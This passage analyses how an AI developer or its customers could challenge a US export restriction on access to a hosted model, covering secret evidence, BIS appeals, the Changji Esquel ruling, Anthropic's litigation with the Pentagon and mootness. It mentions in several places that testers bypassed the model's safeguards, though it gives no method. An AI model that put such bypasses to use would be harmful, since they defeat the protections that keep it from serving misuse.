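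The same court set a minimum for what a government must disclose in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a citizen of both France and Algeria, had lived in Britain for years with his British wife. Britain refused to let him return on security grounds and gave its main reasons only in a closed hearing. The court held that the government had to tell him at least "the essence of the grounds" but could withhold the evidence itself. That minimum is firmer than the American one, since Graber required reasons only where national security did not prevent the government from giving them.

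Neither case was about exports, but a national authority applies EU law when it restricts an exporter under the EU's dual-use regulation, so the exporter can ask for effective review by a court. A French developer would have a good argument that it should at least learn whether the authority feared a bypass, theft of the weights or a particular foreign customer. The authority would reply that a company losing sales needs less protection than a man who cannot go home to his family.

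In Britain, a court can hold a closed hearing without the affected party or its lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, reads the secret material and argues for the party. The advocate can challenge the evidence and press the government to disclose more of it, but after reading the secret material generally needs permission to discuss the case with the party. This is a serious problem in technical disputes because the advocate may not know that a supposedly alarming result is routine, and usually cannot ask the company's engineers.

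*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) is the British case closest to the June order. In 2009 the Treasury ordered Britain's financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear program. A majority of the Supreme Court quashed the order because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and had not justified singling it out from other Iranian banks. The judges had held a closed hearing to read a secret judgment from a lower court, but they said afterwards that nothing in it could have affected their reasoning, which shows that secret evidence can turn out to be much less important than it seemed before a judge read it.

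### Ways to test secret evidence

Officials can combine several methods, because each finds different mistakes.

| Method | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Mistaken identity, missing context and simple factual errors | Errors in the details that officials leave out |
| Disclosure to cleared counsel or engineers | Weak reasoning and technical misunderstandings | Errors that only their uncleared colleagues would notice |
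| Independent tester | False or exaggerated claims about a bypass | Errors about who is using the model, or a poor judgment about how much risk to accept |
| Sealed file for the judge | A finding with no evidence behind it, or evidence that does not fit the legal test | A plausible error that only the company could explain |
| Classified briefing for legislators | Repeated misuse of a power, or a badly written law | One company's losses, at least in time to help it |
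| Later publication | Poor testing methods and unfair damage to a reputation | Harm that the restriction has already done |

BIS already has rules for some of this. Under eCFR's *Matter protected against disclosure*, a judge in a BIS enforcement case can tell the agency to write an unclassified summary and can check it against the original for accuracy and unnecessary omissions. If a summary is not enough, the judge can either let the parties arrange security clearances or give the company's lawyer access under a protective order. But these rules cover proceedings against someone accused of breaking export law, so a company that defied an is-informed letter could see more of BIS's evidence than one that obeyed it.

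A lawyer with a clearance can test whether the evidence meets the legal standard, but an engineer is more useful for judging a bypass. The engineer usually needs no clearance, because a commercial report about a model is not normally classified, and a written promise of confidentiality should be enough. For classified material, cleared outsiders can contribute a great deal, as the National Research Council's encryption committee did, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Graber cited an earlier case in which military secrets leaked after the government showed them to a few lawyers.

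An independent tester needs access to the model and to the original method. CAISI reviewed Fable 5's safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. It could check Anthropic's claims, but it is not independent of Lutnick. Rasser proposes accrediting several competing evaluators, with rules on conflicts of interest, and publishing unclassified findings. He argues that a developer's fate should not depend on a competitor's private report that nobody has independently confirmed.

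A sealed file is easy to arrange and protects secrets well, but the judge hears only the government's side. Sentelle wrote that material that looks harmless to a judge can reveal a lot to a foreign intelligence officer. Judges are therefore reluctant to overrule officials on either the evidence or the need for secrecy. They can examine the government's case more closely if the company has seen a summary of the evidence and suggested questions.

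Legislators can ask broader questions. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked Lutnick who had taken part in the technical evaluations behind his order, including contractors and outside evaluators. An answer would have shown whether anyone other than Amazon had confirmed the bypass. The members also offered a classified session, so secrecy was a poor reason to withhold the answer.

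### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company tells Commerce in confidence that its researchers have bypassed the safeguards of another company's hosted model. Commerce also has a classified report that a foreign military service has used the model through false accounts, and Commerce restricts the model the same day. The table shows what officials could reasonably disclose.

| | The developer | The court, if the developer sues | The public |
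|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The full bypass method and results, the legal finding, and the fact that classified evidence also exists | The confidential report and the intelligence, under seal | The order, its legal basis and end date, and a statement that testers bypassed some safeguards |
| Day 14 | An independent tester's results and an unclassified summary of the intelligence | The developer's reply, and the summary alongside the original | Whether the tester confirmed the bypass, how serious it is, and whether a fix exists |
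| Day 90 | A final decision with reasons, and the rest of the unclassified record | The complete record, including material that remains secret | The decision, success rates, comparisons with other models, and a redacted version of the report |

If the cloud company wants to remain anonymous, Commerce could withhold its name at first but should disclose whether the company competes with or has invested in the developer. The name matters less once the developer has reproduced the bypass, because the result no longer depends on trusting the source.

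By day 14 the tester should know whether the bypass works on harder tasks. Rasser would require a written decision within 30 days, so two weeks is a reasonable time for a progress report. If the tester finds only routine results, Commerce should lift the order unless the intelligence alone can support it.

The developer can help test the intelligence too. Commerce might tell it that "accounts linked to a foreign military service used the model in May". The developer could then search its records and perhaps find the accounts, or show that they had made only harmless requests. If revealing even the month to the company would expose the source, Commerce could share it with just one employee who has a security clearance. If no employee could safely see any of the intelligence, the judge would have to rely on the sealed file and should be more skeptical of it, because nobody from the company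 would have had a chance to explain the evidence.

A fix by day 90 would remove most of the reason for keeping the bypass secret. If other developers' models have the same weakness, Commerce should warn those developers privately and delay publishing the method, but it could still publish the success rates. The intelligence source may have to stay secret for decades, but the public can at least learn that the decision rested partly on classified evidence and whether a judge has read it.

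## Contesting a restriction

A company that receives an is-informed letter can negotiate with officials, apply for a license, appeal within the Commerce Department or sue. It can do several of these at once, but most companies would try them in roughly that order, because suing a regulator is slow and can harm later dealings with it.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | Does the restriction pause? |
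|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The official who imposed the restriction, or someone more senior | None | Only if officials agree |
| License application | BIS, after Defense, Energy and State have had a chance to review it | 90 days, though BIS can stop the clock for several reasons | No |
| Appeal under Part 756 | The under secretary who runs BIS | 45 days to file, then "a reasonable time" for the decision | Only if the under secretary grants a stay |
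| Lawsuit | A federal judge | Usually six years to file; the judge has no deadline | Only if the judge orders it |

### Negotiation and license applications

Negotiations ended both the June order and the chip-design letters of 2025, though the 2025 talks were between the American and Chinese governments. Anthropic had its models back online in under three weeks, probably faster than through any formal route. But a company has to negotiate while its product is offline, and officials don't have to give it reasons or meet a deadline. A deal also leaves the legal questions unresolved. A company that complies while it negotiates should state in writing that it does not concede that it needs a license. Otherwise officials could later cite its silence as agreement that serving foreign users is exporting.

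A license application at least forces a decision, because BIS must resolve it or refer it to the president within 90 days. If Anthropic had applied on June 12, BIS could have taken until September 10. When the reviewing departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee that Commerce chairs. The chair normally decides, but under section 4822 of the U.S. Code the committee may settle disputes over emerging technology by majority vote. Other departments could then outvote Commerce, which might help a developer whose model the Defense Department wants allies to have.

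The procedure suits a seller with one shipment and a known buyer. Anthropic could not have named all its users, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. A developer in that position would do better to apply first for the people it can identify, such as its own foreign engineers and the staff of a few large institutions. Lutnick exempted much the same groups on June 26. The exporter must apply, so a customer cannot use this route without the developer.

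### Appealing to the head of BIS

Under BIS's *Part 756*, "any person directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action may appeal to the under secretary. The rule excludes several kinds of action, including new regulations, penalties and decisions on requests to leave the Entity List. It does not mention is-informed letters, so they can probably be appealed.

BIS could argue that a letter imposing a new license requirement amounts to a regulation, but section 744.22 lists individual notice separately from amending the regulations. It could also argue that Lutnick, not BIS, acted in June, but that could weaken its own position because section 744.22 gives the power to BIS.

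Parties other than the company that received the letter can also appeal. A customer that lost access to Fable 5 was directly and adversely affected in the ordinary sense of those words, so it could at least have tried. The 45-day appeal period runs from the date on the written notice, and a phone call alone would not start it. Anthropic and its customers would have had until July 27.

The appellant must explain in writing how the action harms it and why the under secretary should reverse or change the action. The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, but the under secretary may refuse. The rules of evidence do not apply at a hearing, though the under secretary can require sworn testimony on disputed facts. The under secretary must give a written decision with reasons, and that decision is final.

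Getting those written reasons may be the best argument for appealing, because an appeal may give the company its first right to an explanation. But the odds of winning look poor. An appeal in June would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, whose boss had signed the order and who later defended it before Congress.

Appealing may also help in a later lawsuit. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a company can usually sue over a final decision without first using an optional appeal. Congress excluded export controls from that part of the APA, so a judge could require a company that skipped the Part 756 appeal to file one before suing. A company that needs fast relief could file the appeal, ask for a stay the same day, and sue if the under secretary refuses or does not answer.

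### What ECRA leaves to the courts

In an ordinary case under the APA, a judge can set aside an agency's decision because it exceeds the statute, skips a required step, or is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision is arbitrary and capricious if, for example, the agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. The judge works from the administrative record, the material the agency had when it decided.

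Section 4821 of ECRA removes these protections for export controls, except that BIS can impose civil penalties only after a formal hearing. A company that obeys a letter gets no such hearing.

A company can still bring constitutional claims, because courts assume that Congress has not barred them unless it says so very clearly, and section 4821 mentions only the APA. A company can also ask for ultra vires review, in which a judge checks whether an agency plainly exceeded its statutory power.

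#### Changji Esquel

The leading case on ultra vires review under ECRA concerned a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang, a region where the US government has found that China imprisons Uyghurs and forces them to work. In July 2020, Commerce put the mill's owner, Changji Esquel, and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List over alleged human rights abuses, and found that Changji used forced labor. Changji denied the finding and asked Commerce to remove it from the list. A year later it sued. Its parent group said at the end of August that it and Commerce had been unable to resolve the dispute, according to Just Style.

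Changji sought a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the listing while the case went on. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win the case and that, without the order, it will suffer harm that can't be repaired later. The judge must also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. The trial judge refused the injunction in 2021, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in July 2022.

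Changji argued mainly that the text of ECRA did not allow Commerce to list a company for human rights abuses. Congress told Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten the country "pursuant to" one paragraph of the statute's policy section. That paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear three paragraphs later.

Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, began with how little he could review. A company has to satisfy three conditions:

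1. Congress has not expressly ruled out the review it wants.
2. It has no other way to get its statutory claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The challenger must show an error so extreme that it is "jurisdictional or nearly so", not just an ordinary mistake about what a statute means. Judge Katsas repeated an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of a football game.

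Changji could not meet the third condition. ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute unless the law prohibits it, and protecting human rights is one of the statute's purposes. The paragraph that Changji relied on required some listings and did not mention others, and Katsas did not treat that omission as a prohibition. Changji's lawyers conceded at the hearing that Commerce could probably have made a separate list of human rights abusers. Katsas added that judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security, which makes an already demanding test harder to meet.

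Changji then argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could be ultra vires. Even if it could, he would not examine whether Commerce had enough evidence or had explained its decision properly, because Congress had barred that kind of review. He therefore never considered whether the mill used forced labor, a question that a European court would have had to consider under *Kadi II*.

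Katsas did not decide Changji's due process claim in *Changji Esquel*, because the ruling was on a preliminary injunction and Changji had not based its request on that claim. The narrow test still looks secure. The Supreme Court used the same football comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* in 2025. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it based that ruling on the section of the APA that governs court review, which ECRA excludes.

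### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but it was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. That case shows how much difference ordinary review makes.

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company under section 3252 of title 10, a procurement law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

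In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27, without a trial. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) She called the administrative record "slim". The whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

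Lin checked the memorandum against the rest of the record and the evidence in the case:

- Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He did not explain how, and Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The government dropped the point and argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage.
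- Pentagon rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael ran research and engineering.
- Hegseth had to decide that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees and discussed none.
- The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that the company was a hostile threat.

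She concluded that officials had wanted to punish the company for criticizing them in public. The table shows which of her findings a developer could hope to obtain in an export case.

| Question | Lin's answer | Legal basis | Could a judge reach it under ECRA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Hegseth forbid contractors all business with Anthropic? | No, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it | APA | Only as an ultra vires claim, though a concession like that might satisfy even *Changji Esquel* |
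| Did Anthropic fit the definition of a supply chain risk? | No | APA | Only if the error was extreme |
| Did officials follow the required steps? | No | APA | Only for a clear command in the statute, and probably not for a regulation |
| Were the stated reasons plausible and genuine? | No | APA | Not as a separate claim |
| Could other agencies lawfully order an end to using Anthropic's products? | Not the agencies that had issued final orders | APA | No, since ECRA excludes that section too |
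| Did officials retaliate against speech? | Yes | First Amendment | Yes |
| Did Anthropic get notice and a chance to reply first? | No | Fifth Amendment | Yes |
| Did Trump exceed his constitutional powers in ordering agencies to stop? | Anthropic had not shown it | Ultra vires | Yes, but the claim failed here too |

The evidence would still have been useful without APA review, because Lin relied on many of the same facts for her constitutional findings and noted that constitutional claims are not limited to the administrative record. A developer with a good constitutional claim might therefore get testimony and emails that it could never get by attacking BIS's reasoning directly.

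The judgment has not settled the dispute, because the Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second procurement law, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the exclusion. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the government. Katsas, who had also written *Changji Esquel*, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Krumins's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reports that he also found no breach of the statute or the Constitution.

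On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that observers expected the government to appeal, but it is unclear whether it has. The government's earlier appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

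Two courts therefore interpreted much the same events in opposite ways within a month. They applied different statutes, but the split suggests that a developer should choose carefully where to sue. Anthropic could have challenged the June order in California, where *Changji Esquel* is persuasive but not binding.

### Claims against a control on model access

A developer's best argument on the merits is probably that access is not an export, and it survives the statutory bar because Congress defined "export" in ECRA itself. The standard would be hard to meet, though, because a definition is not a specific prohibition and the government would point to its power to take any other necessary action. The developer's best reply is that ECRA gives Commerce no power over something that is not an export, so the error is jurisdictional. BIS's 2014 advice helps to show that the error is plain. The pending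 Remote Access Security Act helps much less, because when Changji cited an unpassed bill as proof that Commerce lacked a power, Katsas answered that Congress may simply have wanted to settle the argument. A developer would have a fairly small chance of success under this test, though a good one under ordinary review.

The claim that section 744.22 does not reach that far is harder to win. The text favors the developer, but section 744.22 is a regulation, and Katsas doubted that violating a regulation can support such a claim at all. A judge who followed him would also refuse to consider whether the evidence showed a real risk of diversion. This result is perverse, because the part of the June order least supported by its legal basis is the hardest to challenge.

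Section 4817 gives a developer more grounds for a challenge because its limits are written into the statute. The bar on controlling informational materials is an express prohibition, which ultra vires review requires, but it may not cover a model's replies. The developer's stronger argument is the lack of any known interagency finding. Even if the developer won on section 4817, the order would still stand under section 744.22.

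The bar does not block due process claims, and a developer with paying foreign customers has a reasonable one. Lin identifies another possible basis for a claim, which is that the government damaged a company's reputation and also took away a legal right. Lin explains that the D.C. Circuit accepted such a claim in August 2026 from Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Lutnick's export letter fits this theory less well because it was private and described a risk from the models' users, not disloyalty by the company. Even a successful claim may bring limited relief, since the D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's case back for a fairer procedure but left the label in place in the meantime.

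A free-speech claim also survives. It is strongest for someone who wants to publish weights, for the reasons raised in the encryption cases, and is untested for a model's replies. ECRA's limits on judicial review could help the claim, because one fault the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules was that an applicant could not get prompt review by a court. If a judge decided that replies are speech and that BIS was licensing them, the government would have trouble identifying an adequate safeguard.

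Retaliation would be hard to prove on the public evidence. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Hegseth made Lin's task easy by publicly accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Lutnick's letter, as reported, contains nothing like that, and Amazon's finding gave officials a separate reason to act the next day. Anthropic could answer that Commerce is not known to have restricted the other American models that reproduced the same results, and that the administration had been hostile for months. Those facts make the claim plausible, but Anthropic would probably need internal emails to prove it.

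### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The only reported challenge to the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had a contract for Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order covered them even though their employer is American.

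Legion sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that no export classification covers access to a hosted model, that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA, and that all leading models can find flaws in code. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up later. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction.

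Legion's position had some weaknesses. The order was addressed to Anthropic, so the government could have argued that Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans. Legion anticipated this argument, stating that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command. Legion's due process claim would have been weaker than Anthropic's, because the order affected Legion only indirectly. Judges also usually rely on the APA to vacate an agency's order, so Legion might have had to settle for an injunction.

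Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so the court never ruled on these points. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that the firm represented Legion, so its criticism of Commerce's letters comes from counsel for one side. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

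### Why short orders escape review

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. Once the government lifts a restriction, a request to lift it is normally moot, and the judge must dismiss the case. A claim for money would keep the dispute alive, but the federal government is generally immune from damages for this kind of loss.

The June order lasted 18 days. Legion filed on the eleventh day, and the government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. Even in the Pentagon case, where Judge Lin moved quickly, the preliminary injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued. Changji waited two years after its listing for an appeals court ruling, which covered only interim relief. An agency that keeps its orders short, or withdraws them when a judge shows interest, can therefore avoid a ruling for a long time, even without planning to.

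Mootness has two main exceptions. Under the first, the government cannot end a case merely by stopping what it was doing. It must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off its No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not ruled out listing him again. Lin applied this exception against the Pentagon, which was still defending its actions and would not agree to an order barring it from repeating them.

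The second exception covers disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same party. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short to litigate, so an 18-day order is easily short enough. It is harder to show that the same company will probably face a similar order again.

Anthropic could have made a good case under either exception, because Lutnick had reserved the right to require a license again. Legion would have had more trouble, because it had to predict both another order and another shutdown that affected its Canadian staff. It could still have asked for a declaration that using a hosted model is not an export, which would have mattered to Legion no matter which model Commerce restricted next.

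A developer that wants a ruling should therefore sue within days and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant almost immediately. It should also avoid promising to drop its claims in any settlement. Few companies will do this, because once a developer has its product back, there is little reason for it to keep fighting a department that can restrict it again, or for its customers to pay for the lawsuit.
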